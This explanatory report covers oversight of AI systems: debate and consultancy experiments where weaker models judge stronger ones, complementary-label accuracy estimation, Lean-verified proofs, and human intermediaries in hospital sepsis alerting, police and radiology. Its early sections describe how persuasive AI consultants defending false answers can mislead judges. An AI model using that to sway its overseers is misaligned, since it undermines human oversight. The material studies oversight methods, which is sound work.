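Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Debate helps AI judges less reliably than it helps human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, when the judges had no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Three small open models also got worse, one falling from 72% to 48%.

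Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. In debate, one model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the first model defended its own solution without a critic. The measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

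Debate raised this measure by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. In one of those two, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% when a critic took part.

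Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and they involved only problems that a computer can mark. In preliminary tests on the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap with debate. A single critique, with no rebuttals, gave nearly all the benefit. That would suit a hospital, where nobody has time for a long debate, but a physician can check only part of what a critic might say. If the critic objects that a sepsis score is unreliable because the patient has had no blood count, the physician can see whether there is a blood count but has to trust the critic that scores without one are unreliable.

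### Specialists who can only say no

A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's problem isn't the heart without knowing what it is. A complementary label marks one particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, proposed learning from such labels to make data cheaper to collect, since ruling out one category takes less care than picking the right one from a long list. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use complementary labels to assess AI systems whose answers span too many specialties for one person to check.

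Their protocol estimates how often an AI system is right on multiple-choice questions when nobody has an answer key:

1. The researchers find one specialist for each option. If the four options are diagnoses from four fields, they need four specialists.
2. For each question they pick one specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's own option is the answer.
3. If the specialist says yes, they know the right answer, which is an ordinary label.
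4. If the specialist says no, they have ruled out one option, which is a complementary label.
5. They put the questions to the AI system. Among those with a complementary label, they count how often it avoids the rejected option. This share is q.

A system can avoid the rejected option and still be wrong, so q is higher than the accuracy, A. The correction follows from the random choice of specialist. If the system is right, it always avoids the rejected option. If it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, where K is the number of options, and the rejected one is equally likely to be any of these. It then avoids the rejected option with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Together, the two cases give

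q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1),

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 0.90, accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70. To check this, suppose the system gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. A third of its 300 wrong answers, or 100, fall on the rejected option, so it avoids that option 900 times.

The estimate is less precise than one from an answer key, because an error of one point in q becomes an error of three points in A. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n complementary ones. In the example, matching 100 ordinary labels takes (1 + 2/0.70) × 100, or about 386, complementary labels. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it would take 7,100.

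However, the protocol also produces ordinary labels. With four options, a randomly chosen specialist says yes a quarter of the time, so collecting 386 rejections takes about 515 questions, of which 129 end with a confirmed answer. Those 129 alone are more informative than 100 ordinary labels, and adding the rejections makes the whole set worth about 229 ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues give formulas for combining confirmed answers and rejections.

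Yin and colleagues tested the method on Japanese company reports classified by industry (16 in all) and on abstracts of medical papers classified by type of disease. No financial analyst or physician took part. The researchers generated the specialists' answers from the benchmarks' own labels, so every rejection was correct. On the medical abstracts, ordinary labels put the AI system's accuracy at 70.4%, complementary labels alone at 68.8%, and the best combination at 69.7%. On the larger set of company reports, the figures were 21.7%, 26.6% and 22.6%. The researchers also used the estimates to choose among designs for AI systems, and the chosen designs beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks. The tests confirm the mathematics and show how noisy the estimates can be, but they don't show how well real specialists would do.

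### Where the assumptions could fail

The formula works only if each question has exactly one correct option. Patients can have both pneumonia and heart failure, or a disease that is not on the list. If the disease is not on the list, any specialist asked will say no and the AI system's answer must be wrong, but with four options it will still differ from the rejected option three times out of four. The formula then gives an accuracy of 3 × 0.75 − 2 = 25% on questions where the true accuracy is zero.

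Each option must also belong to one specialist who can judge it with certainty. A blood clot in the lung could belong to a cardiologist, a lung specialist or a haematologist, and they may disagree. It is just as important that the specialist is chosen at random. A hospital's existing consultations don't meet this requirement, because physicians call a cardiologist when they suspect the heart. The rejected options would then be the plausible ones, which an AI system is also more likely to choose by mistake. If half of its wrong answers, rather than a third, fell on the rejected option, q would drop to 0.85 and the estimated accuracy would drop from 70% to 55%.

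Even a few wrong rejections distort the estimate a lot. Suppose that 4% of the rejected options are actually correct, and that these mistakes are independent of the AI system's own. With four options and a true accuracy of 70%, q falls to 0.876 and the estimate to 63%. With ten options and the same accuracy, the estimate falls to 46%.

An error rate of 4% is realistic for people with no special training. *CLImage* (2023) showed online workers photographs from ten categories and asked them to pick a label that did *not* fit. They mistakenly picked the label that did fit in 3.9% of cases, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. The workers also favoured certain labels, though *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) describes this imbalance as relatively low. Specialists might do better in their own field, but their questions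 would be harder. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and point to variants of the method for such cases.

### What a verdict leaves undecided

All these methods are for judging whether an answer is right. A sepsis risk of 15% is neither right nor wrong for a single patient, but the ward still has to decide whether to give antibiotics. A debate might convince a physician that pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis, but a 12% chance of a blood clot in the lung could still justify a scan. Yin and colleagues estimate accuracy, which also counts all errors as equally bad. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) comes closer to the question of what to do, since it concerns how cautiously an AI system should act while in use.

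These methods also assume that each judgment has a correct answer that one person can give. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that even when a protocol breaks a hard task into parts, experts may disagree about some of the parts. For example, they may disagree about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and there is no answer key for that question.

None of these experiments pairs a model expert with a domain expert. In sandwiching and debate, the judge lacks domain knowledge and nobody contributes knowledge of how the AI system was built and tested. In Yin and colleagues' protocol, all the specialists are domain experts. Yin and colleagues mention, but did not test, one use that could involve both kinds of expert. When a software service fails for an unknown reason, each engineer can confirm that the fault isn't in their own component. If a hospital's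 sepsis alerts suddenly doubled, the laboratory, the ward and the data team could likewise each rule out a cause.

There is also no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

### An AI assistant as translator

A language model might supply some of what an absent colleague knows. Suppose a physician asks why a patient with an obvious infection has a low sepsis score. An assistant that had read the hospital's test reports could answer that first-hour scores are unreliable without a blood count. It could also tell a data scientist what ward staff do after an alert. If this worked, both would get the knowledge they lack in time to use it, without a meeting.

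None of the oversight experiments above tests such an assistant, and they suggest different conclusions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person who questions a single AI system is in effect in a consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy raised confidence without raising accuracy, but the consultant had to defend the false statement half the time. An assistant would normally give its best answer, as the model did in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, where people gained a great deal. Elasky and colleagues' consultants also defended their own answers, but this made the judges more willing to agree in general, including with wrong answers.

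An assistant is less useful to a physician if it makes the same mistakes as the model it explains. Suppose the model is wrong in 15 of 100 cases, and the assistant warns the physician about 12 of these errors (80%) and never objects to a correct answer. It misses three errors. Now suppose that in 10 of the 15 cases, whatever misled the model also misleads the assistant, so that it explains the wrong answer instead of questioning it. It still catches four of the other five errors, but misses 11 in total. When the assistant raises no objection, the model is now wrong in 11 of 96 cases instead of 3 of 88. A physician who treats the assistant's agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident, and a fluent explanation may make this worse.

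Such overlap is quite likely. Both systems may have learned from records that label a case as sepsis only if a clinician suspected it. The assistant's only information about the model may also come from the developer's documents, and if these don't mention the old scanner, the assistant can't either. Adding another AI system may not solve the problem. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes one that follows a person's conversation with an AI system and, after each turn, sends the person a private warning or stays silent. If this system learned from the same records as the assistant, it could miss the same errors.

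Elasky and colleagues' results suggest a test that a hospital could run before relying on an assistant. The hospital would collect local cases in which the model is known to have been right or wrong, and compare how well the assistant and unaided physicians tell them apart. If the assistant is no better than the physicians, its explanations are unlikely to help. The hospital would also have to find out whether physicians check the assistant's claims. Bowman and colleagues' participants checked claims by asking for quotations from the story. A physician could similarly ask for the passage in the test report, though judging whether the test itself was sound would still take a model expert.

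### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. An author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true as written. The judge doesn't have to understand the proof or trust its author, so it matters much less that the author may know more.

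This became important on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Hardly any mathematician could judge results from so many areas. The release included proofs formalised in Lean (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*), but some results had no formal proof, and OpenAI warned that these might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). For those, readers still had to rely on people who could follow the argument.

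The program can't tell whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. An author who overlooks this may prove a theorem that is true but different from the intended one. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. Reading them is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it requires some knowledge of both the mathematics and the formal language.

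A hospital could use the same approach for some properties of its software. A proof might show that the system sends an alert whenever the sepsis score passes 0.10, but it would not show that the score is calibrated on the hospital's patients or that 0.10 is the right threshold.

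## Field studies: intermediaries between the model and the person who decides

Even a correct alert helps only if a physician notices it, believes it and acts on it. Before Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own sepsis model, an earlier warning system produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, *The Human Body is a Black Box*, 2020). For its next system, Sepsis Watch, the hospital made a nurse the intermediary between the model and the physician. The nurse looked at the model's output, read the patient's chart and telephoned the physician, who made the decision.

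### The Sepsis Watch programme

Sepsis Watch went live on 5 November 2018. Every hour, a deep learning model estimated how likely each adult in the emergency department was to meet Duke's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. A tablet app showed each patient as a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium and red for high. A separate program checked every five minutes for patients who already met the definition and gave them black cards.

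On each 12-hour shift, one rapid response nurse carried the tablet and monitored the emergency department remotely. Rapid response nurses are intensive-care nurses who also look after patients elsewhere in the hospital. The nurse was supposed to call the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient, for every red or black card. The nurse could not diagnose sepsis or order treatment, and the physicians never saw the app.

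If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment, the nurse used the app to check that staff completed the required tests and treatments by the three-hour and six-hour deadlines. The clinicians who designed the programme considered these checks at least as important as the prediction, because they thought most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up.

Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that an average day produced about 14 black cards and seven red cards, in a department with about 200 daily visits. Clinical leaders had agreed that one nurse could handle up to four red cards an hour, so seven a day was far below the limit. A lower threshold would have flagged more patients without overwhelming the nurse, although the physicians might have objected to the extra calls.

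### What each side knew about the model

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses, held between January and April 2019 and lasting about 35 minutes each. Four of the 15 had helped to develop the programme, and several of the study's authors were among the model's inventors, which may have made the findings too favourable.

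Both groups said they lacked the knowledge to assess whether the model was valid, so they judged it by experience. The nurses trusted it. They saw every card and received reports on the programme's results, and some later cared for patients in their own unit whom the model had flagged. The physicians knew the model only through the calls, and they remembered its mistakes. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them, and had received calls about patients who turned out to have a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The seven red cards a day were spread over all the physicians on all shifts, so no physician could have worked out how often the model was right. Several asked to hear about cases they had missed and the model had caught.

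Physicians sometimes asked the nurses why the model had flagged a patient. The nurses couldn't tell them, because the model's output doesn't include reasons. Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner on the programme, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm". In practice the intermediary was a second domain expert, who knew sepsis and had read the chart but knew little more than the physician about how the model could fail.

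Staff learned what the model experts knew mainly through training sessions and a one-page sheet called "Model Facts", which Duke designed to resemble a drug label. The sheet listed an AUROC of 0.88 on one set of past patients and 0.94 on another. It included warnings that nobody had tested the model in intensive care or established its accuracy for patients who get sepsis more than once in a long stay. A printed sheet works for warnings about whole groups of patients, but it can't help with a new problem in a single patient. In the four weeks before the launch, clinicians took over promoting the tool, and the statisticians and developers had little contact with frontline staff. The team also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in everything it told staff. This may have made the tool easier to accept, but it also gave physicians less reason to ask how a model that learns from records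 might go wrong.

### From score to order

The uncertainty about a patient changed form each time someone passed the information on.

The model's score ran from 0 to 1, and the app showed any patient above 0.60 in red. At that threshold the positive predictive value was 20%, so anyone who read these scores as percentages would have overestimated the danger at least threefold on average. Replacing the number with a colour prevented that mistake, although the designers did it to spare the nurses mental effort. However, patients at 0.61 and 0.95 got the same red card, and the colour did not show that four out of five red cards were false alarms, which meant five or six of the seven red cards each day.

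The nurse then telephoned the physician. One nurse told Sandhu that the caller usually gave a name, said that a patient had "popped up at high risk for sepsis", mentioned the patient's cough and the treatment so far, and asked, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The physician heard a risk category and some facts that were also in the chart, but neither the score nor the one-in-five record of red cards. Given that record, a red card alone would justify antibiotics on a ward where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because the threshold there is 10%. It would not if a miss were only three times as bad, because the threshold would then be 25%.

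The call could also come late. Nurses felt uncomfortable calling when the chart was nearly empty, so they often waited for more results to have something credible to say, and lost some of the model's lead time. They also grouped several patients into one call and avoided shift changes, which was considerate but added delay. If the physician was resuscitating someone, it could take an hour or two to get through. Before the programme started, half of the patients who developed sepsis in the department met the definition within 1.9 hours of arriving, and a quarter within 50 minutes, so after an hour's wait the physician might already have reached the diagnosis.

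Physicians suspected that the information they received sometimes came from their own actions. One told Sandhu that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a call from Sepsis Watch would follow an hour later, even though the order meant only that they had considered infection. The suspicion is plausible, since the developers gave the model data on what clinicians did, such as giving antibiotics and measuring lactate, because this improved its predictions.

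Suppose a physician puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 10% and orders cultures to be safe. About 6.5% of adults who came to the department had sepsis, compared with 20% of those with a red card, so a red card normally multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 3.6. A physician who takes the nurse's call as new evidence would raise the estimate from 10% to about 29%. But if the order for cultures turned the card red, the call adds no information and the risk is still 10%. With a treatment threshold of 20%, the patient would get antibiotics because the physician had counted the same suspicion twice. The nurse couldn't have warned the physician, since the app did not show what had driven the score.

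At the last handover, the physician had to choose between treating the patient for sepsis, continuing to watch, and ruling sepsis out. The nurse then moved the card to the matching list. In the first version of the app, a nurse could also "snooze" a patient, which hid the patient for 12 hours. The second version, from January 2019, kept every patient visible and raised the comment limit from 80 characters to 200, which gave a little more room to record doubts.

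When a physician rejected a warning, the conversation usually ended. "If they tell me that they're not worried about sepsis, I don't disagree," one nurse said, explaining that the physician could see the patient while the nurse saw only a screen. Some physicians reported, however, that a call led them to watch the patient more closely or order tests sooner even when they rejected the warning.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight help locate the weakness. The physician could act but knew little about the model, while the nurse, who knew somewhat more about its record, could act on that knowledge only by persuasion.

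### The nurses' unrecognised work

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the programme while Duke was still preparing it. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit. The team already knew that statistics would convince hospital managers but that clinicians would want to hear about individual patients. Physicians feared losing autonomy and worried that nurses would have to interpret the tool without the training for it. A nurse also said that "your numbers are only as good as the one who's interpreting them."

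Sendak and colleagues found that the nurses began reading the chart before each call because they expected questions. The designers had not originally included this step in the workflow. The case study covers two and a half years and includes 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. It also suggests that clinicians trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience.

Much of the rapid response nurses' work with Sepsis Watch was diplomacy. They had hardly dealt with the emergency physicians before, and now they were calling senior doctors they had never met to suggest that the doctors might be missing something. Some physicians asked whether the calls were related to lawsuits, since a record of a warning they had rejected might count against them if the patient got worse. Nurses learned to ask whether it was a good time, to be brief and to show at once that they had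 read the chart. According to MIT, the management researcher Kellogg found that physicians had resisted the tool because they felt overridden, and that it helped to change the procedure so that nurses took care to protect the doctors' autonomy.

Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call this repair work. Their report *Repairing Innovation*, published by the research institute Data & Society, argues that a new AI system breaks existing working relationships and that someone has to repair them before the system can function. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, which often goes unseen and undervalued. Elish discusses it with Sarro and with William Ratliff, who managed the programme, in Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*.

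Duke estimated that its staff spent about 8,000 hours developing and introducing Sepsis Watch, not counting the time of students and trainees. Some of those hours went into building relationships, which a hospital does not get by licensing the model. A hospital that budgets only for software may end up relying on pop-up alerts again.

### What is known about the results

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) built the system. DIHI's *Sepsis Watch™* cites federal figures showing that the hospital completed the three-hour set of sepsis tests and treatments twice as often during the six-month pilot as it had on average over the previous two years. The federal measure must be stricter than the one in the developers' own data, because 51% of patients with sepsis in those data had already received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture on time in the half-year before the launch,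 and that share could not have doubled.

The model may have contributed little to the improvement. Nurses were now checking that staff completed each treatment, which would raise compliance even if every physician had recognised sepsis unaided. Hospitals also faced growing pressure as the federal measure moved towards public reporting. Higher compliance does not show that more patients survived. Duke University's registration of the clinical study, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists the study as completed with 32,003 patients in a single group, but shows no results. Sendak and colleagues write in their implementation report that they did not randomise because clinicians may struggle to work both with and without computer support, and because the same few trained nurses would have influenced both groups.

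The registration also describes a planned second phase in which rapid response nurses could place orders for suitable patients themselves. This would have removed a step between the model and the order, and made the nurses decision-makers instead of intermediaries.

By June 2019 the programme was running in all three of Duke's emergency departments, and Duke later licensed the model to Cohere Med, according to DIHI. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model's predictions in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the predictions remain accurate elsewhere, but not whether the telephone calls would work there.

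A similar arrangement in California produced better evidence on patient outcomes. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares patients before and after two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health introduced a model that alerted nurses. The study included 6,217 adults with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023. Compliance with the recommended treatments rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the rate of in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. The nurses reported telling a physician or other provider in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner.

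That fits the idea that the nurses' messages helped, but there are other explanations. Nurses may have passed on the alert when the patient looked sickest, and those patients would have got antibiotics quickly anyway. The pandemic also changed who was in hospital over those two years. In the other 45% of cases, the nurses may have been filtering out unimportant alerts or holding back some important ones.

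### Police officers and radiologists

Duke's nurses took care to leave the decision to the physician, but intermediaries in the Dutch police gradually gained influence over their managers' decisions. In *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) followed the force for 31 months as it introduced a learning algorithm that predicted crime. Intelligence officers were assigned to translate its predictions for police managers. At first they only passed the predictions on. Later they interpreted them, and later still they selected what the managers would hear. Because the officers could not find out the reasons for the algorithm's predictions, they eventually substituted their own judgment.

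The officers may have been right to do so, since they knew the area and the algorithm could have been poor. The study was not designed to test whose predictions were better. But a manager who mistakes an officer's opinion for the algorithm's recommendation will misjudge both the officer and the algorithm. The manager may blame the algorithm if the recommendation fails, and the force may keep paying for software that nobody is using if it succeeds.

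Neither the nurses nor the officers could explain the model's output. Rank may account for some of the difference in how they responded. The nurses were calling senior physicians who had the patient in front of them and could contradict them at once. A police manager who hears where burglaries are likely next week can't immediately check the prediction.

Radiologists usually have no intermediary. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer, or estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgment and came without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain. Only the lung cancer specialists regularly took the results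 into account. They had developed ways of questioning a result by relating what the tool had marked to what they saw themselves. The radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and left the tool's results out of their final decisions.

Recent interviews in Belgium suggest that the problem persists. For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians in late 2025. They asked about a planned tool for reading prostate scans, so the answers are partly expectations, although seven of the physicians had already used AI in their practice. The physicians repeatedly complained that AI gives an answer even where a physician would hesitate. "The software will never say that it doesn't know", one radiologist said. They trusted AI least in the grey zones between clear cases, where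 they thought it would be most valuable.

A tool that withheld doubtful results would address this complaint, but the selective-prediction experiment by Jabbour and colleagues showed that clinicians can misinterpret the absence of a result too.

The Belgian physicians also objected to answering for a system they could neither inspect nor change. One radiologist said that if physicians still had to supervise everything and take the responsibility, the software was not worth the money. Another feared that mentioning AI would make reports less clear. Radiologists are also intermediaries, because a urologist relies on their report when deciding on a biopsy. If the report doesn't mention that the software and the radiologist disagreed, the urologist can't take that into account.

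### Arguments for and against an intermediary

One argument for an intermediary is that physicians may pay more attention to a person than to an automated alert. Duke's physicians said that they often ignored pop-ups but listened when a person called, and that the calls tired them less. An intermediary can also add context. A nurse who sees that the patient already has antibiotics can skip the call, and Duke later dropped the requirement to call in such cases. A nurse who handles all the alerts also sees thousands a year, far more than any one physician, and can learn what typical false alarms look like.

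Without any of this, an alert can turn into an order. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis alert for an elderly woman who had just reached a Nevada hospital with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Duke's nurses instead phrased the alert as a question to a physician, which left room for someone to disagree.

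However, each person in the chain passes on less than they received. Duke's physicians complained that many calls gave them no new information, interrupted their work and left them to inform the residents and bedside nurses. At the start of the pilot, the rapid response nurse called a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse about outstanding treatments. The programme later had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly, and messages got through better.

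An intermediary also influences decisions without being responsible for the result. Duke's nurses decided when to call and which facts to mention first, and either choice could sway a busy physician, who remained responsible for the patient. The Dutch officers had even more influence. It would help if intermediaries reported the model's output separately from their own opinion. For example, a nurse could tell the physician that the card is red, that one in five red cards is a true case, and whether the chart makes the nurse more or less worried. None of the published accounts of Sepsis Watch describes such a rule.

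The arrangement also depends on a few people. One nurse at a time covered the whole department and also had duties elsewhere. The nurses told Sandhu that the role takes clinical judgment, knowledge of sepsis and the confidence to talk to unfamiliar senior doctors, and that someone without a good grasp of sepsis might rely too heavily on the model. If the experienced nurses leave, the hospital loses their knowledge of typical false alarms unless somebody has written it down.

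The Duke and San Diego programmes are fairly good evidence for using an intermediary where physicians are too busy to deal with alerts themselves. They are weaker evidence for using one as a check on the model, because the nurses were no better able to test it than the physicians were. Testing it would require regular contact with model experts. Duke had a limited form of this, as nurses could report problems through a two-minute survey on the tablet or in meetings with the team, and a committee reviewed proposed changes. But these channels were meant to improve the system over weeks, which was too slow for a nurse who needed an answer about a puzzling red card within the hour.

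### Why field studies cannot count the errors caught

Observation often reveals behavior that nobody planned. A laboratory experiment would not have shown that nurses wait for the chart to fill up, or that physicians suspect the model's output reflects their own suspicions. Researchers who stay long enough can also see roles change. The intermediaries at the Dutch police were messengers in the first months, and an interviewer who visited only then would have missed how their role changed.

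Counting the errors that an intermediary catches is much harder, partly because an observer would see so few. At Duke's average rate, someone sitting beside the nurse for 30 hours would observe about 26 calls. Around nine would concern red cards, and about two of those nine patients would have sepsis. The observer would not hear about patients with sepsis whom the model had missed, because nobody would call about them.

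It is also often unclear what counts as an error. If the physician rejects a red card and the patient goes home, the alarm may have been false, or the patient may fall ill the next day and go to another hospital. If the physician accepts the warning, treatment may prevent the sepsis and make a true alarm look false. Reviewing the charts afterwards doesn't fully settle this, because experts often disagree about whether a patient had sepsis.

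Most importantly, observers see only what happened with the intermediary in place. To know what the nurse added, they would need to know what the physician would have done without the call. Interviews can't show this, because people are poor judges of what they would have noticed anyway, and the physicians at Duke were confident that they rarely overlooked sepsis.

A hospital could have physicians record their own estimate of the risk before and after each call, and have nurses note whether they agreed with the card. Comparing these notes with what later happened to the patients would show whose doubts were worth heeding. To measure the effect of the calls on patients, the hospital would have to introduce the calls in different departments at different times, in random order. Sendak and colleagues propose a similar trial that would randomise whole sites instead of individual patients.

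## Hospital review boards: case reports and surveys

Nurses like those who ran Sepsis Watch deal with one alert at a time. Someone has to decide beforehand which models the hospital runs, what score triggers an alert, and when to switch a model off. Many hospitals now give these decisions to a review board. A board meets too rarely to check whether a 15% estimate is right for one patient, but it can use what is known about hundreds of past patients to set a rule that staff apply to the next patient.

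### Choosing a threshold in Toronto

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto started its machine-learning programme in 2023. According to Yan and colleagues, every project needs a clinical champion, a clinician willing to give it time, and a steering group drawn from several professions. The outcome has to be important, fairly common and measurable in the records, and knowing a patient's risk has to change what staff do. A project to predict vomiting in children with cancer met these conditions. Staff often don't follow the existing guidelines for preventing it, so a high predicted risk could prompt a treatment that everyone already agrees on.

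Many champions couldn't usefully complete the intake form alone, and the data scientist's help with it resembles the remedy that the research on hidden profiles suggested. A data scientist who asks how a treatment plan gets into the record may learn something the clinician would not have thought to mention.

Once there is a model, the steering group chooses its threshold from a menu. Yan and colleagues' hypothetical example covers 930 patients over ten months, of whom 205 have the outcome. It offers three thresholds, and each step down finds more cases and causes more false alarms:

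| Step | Extra alerts | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no alerts to 0.586 | 72 | 39 | 33 | 0.8 |
| From 0.586 to 0.192 | 422 | 115 | 307 | 2.7 |
| From 0.192 to 0.182 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |

A group that prefers 0.192 to 0.586 implicitly treats finding one case as worth more than about 2.7 false alarms. If each alert takes a specialist an hour, the group is willing to have specialists spend 307 hours on patients who don't need them to reach 115 more who do.

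In the last row, the step to 0.182 adds fewer false alarms per extra case found than the step before it, so a group that accepts 2.7 false alarms per case should take this step too. On these figures, 0.192 is therefore never the best of the three thresholds. It was included because it maximises Youden's index, which adds sensitivity to the share of healthy patients the model correctly does not flag, and ignores how bad each error is. Eight cases are too few to prove anything, but a physician would probably not notice the problem, and a data scientist would have no reason to look for it before hearing how much a found case is worth.

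At a threshold of 0.192, the model flags 494 of the 930 patients and finds 154 of the cases, compared with about 109 if 494 patients were picked at random. At 0.586, it flags 72 patients and finds 39 cases, compared with about 16 at random. The lower threshold finds far more cases, but much of that comes from flagging so many patients.

Yan and colleagues warn that alerts are of little use if staff can't respond to them. Suppose the team can see 25 patients a month and takes the alerts in the order they arrive. At a threshold of 0.192, it would see about half of the flagged patients and find about 78 cases in ten months. If the threshold were set to produce only 250 alerts in that time, the team should find more cases, because it would see the patients with the highest scores. A steering group that knows its team's capacity should therefore ask the data scientists to add a row to the table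 for a threshold that matches it.

The programme also breaks down each model's results by sex, age, language and neighbourhood income, and may use different thresholds for different groups of patients. Since a model often can't meet every definition of fairness at once, the clinical champion helps decide which definition matters most for the project.

### Silent trials

The model runs in a silent trial on live data before staff see any alerts. In Toronto, the trial ends when the clinical team decides that the model is accurate and useful enough. The model experts produce the evidence, and the domain experts judge whether it is sufficient.

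The length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. In the hypothetical project, about 20 patients a month have the outcome. After two months the team would have about 41 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 75% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. After ten months the margin would be about six points. If the model predicted death within six months, the team would have to wait another six months to learn the last patients' outcomes.

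If the model is good, waiting withholds useful alerts. At the 0.192 threshold, about 15 patients whom the model correctly flags get no alert each month it runs silently. A team that waits ten months to narrow the margin sends about 154 fewer correct alerts, although staff would have recognised some of those patients anyway.

The silent trial gives the team a measurement that isn't affected by anyone's reaction to the alerts. Yan and colleagues describe correcting for such reactions after launch as an open research question. The trial also shows whether the model depends on data that reach the record too late. It can't show how staff will respond to the alerts.

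After launch, the Toronto software checks every night whether the previous month's data and predictions have shifted from those used in development. It also tracks missing and out-of-range values. The clinical team can decide in advance that a certain fall in sensitivity or positive predictive value calls for an adjustment, but such a fall is hard to detect in a single month. With 49 alerts a month and a positive predictive value of 31%, the margin of error is about 13 points, so a fall to 20% could easily be due to chance. A strict rule would therefore raise many false alarms about the model, but loosening it would leave a failing model running for months.

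### The committee at UW Health

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, first set up a separate working group for each model. These groups knew their own models well, but nobody had an overview or applied the same standards to every model. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, describe the committee that UW Health then created. The committee receives every proposal and sets common principles. For each application, it appoints a sub-committee, which does the detailed work and keeps meeting after launch.

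The committee's members come from medicine, nursing, data science, informatics, hospital operations and ethics, and include a law professor and staff from the diversity office. The committee covers models that affect clinical care, including predictions of bed use and length of stay, but not purely financial ones, such as a model that predicts who will pay a bill.

Five principles guide its decisions. The first is that the model must be tested on UW Health's own live data, and clinicians must review whether its target is the right one. Evaluators must report practical measures, such as the alarm rate, as well as statistical ones. The output should reach the right person at the right time and be tied to an intervention whenever possible. Monitoring must include calibration, because patients' absolute risk can change over the years. The last principle is to apply the usual rules of medical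 ethics at every stage.

The person proposing a model answers the basic questions on the intake form, and the sub-committee uses its expertise to complete the rest before approval. In Toronto, one conversation covers the whole form. This is quicker, but a single data scientist may overlook something that a group would catch.

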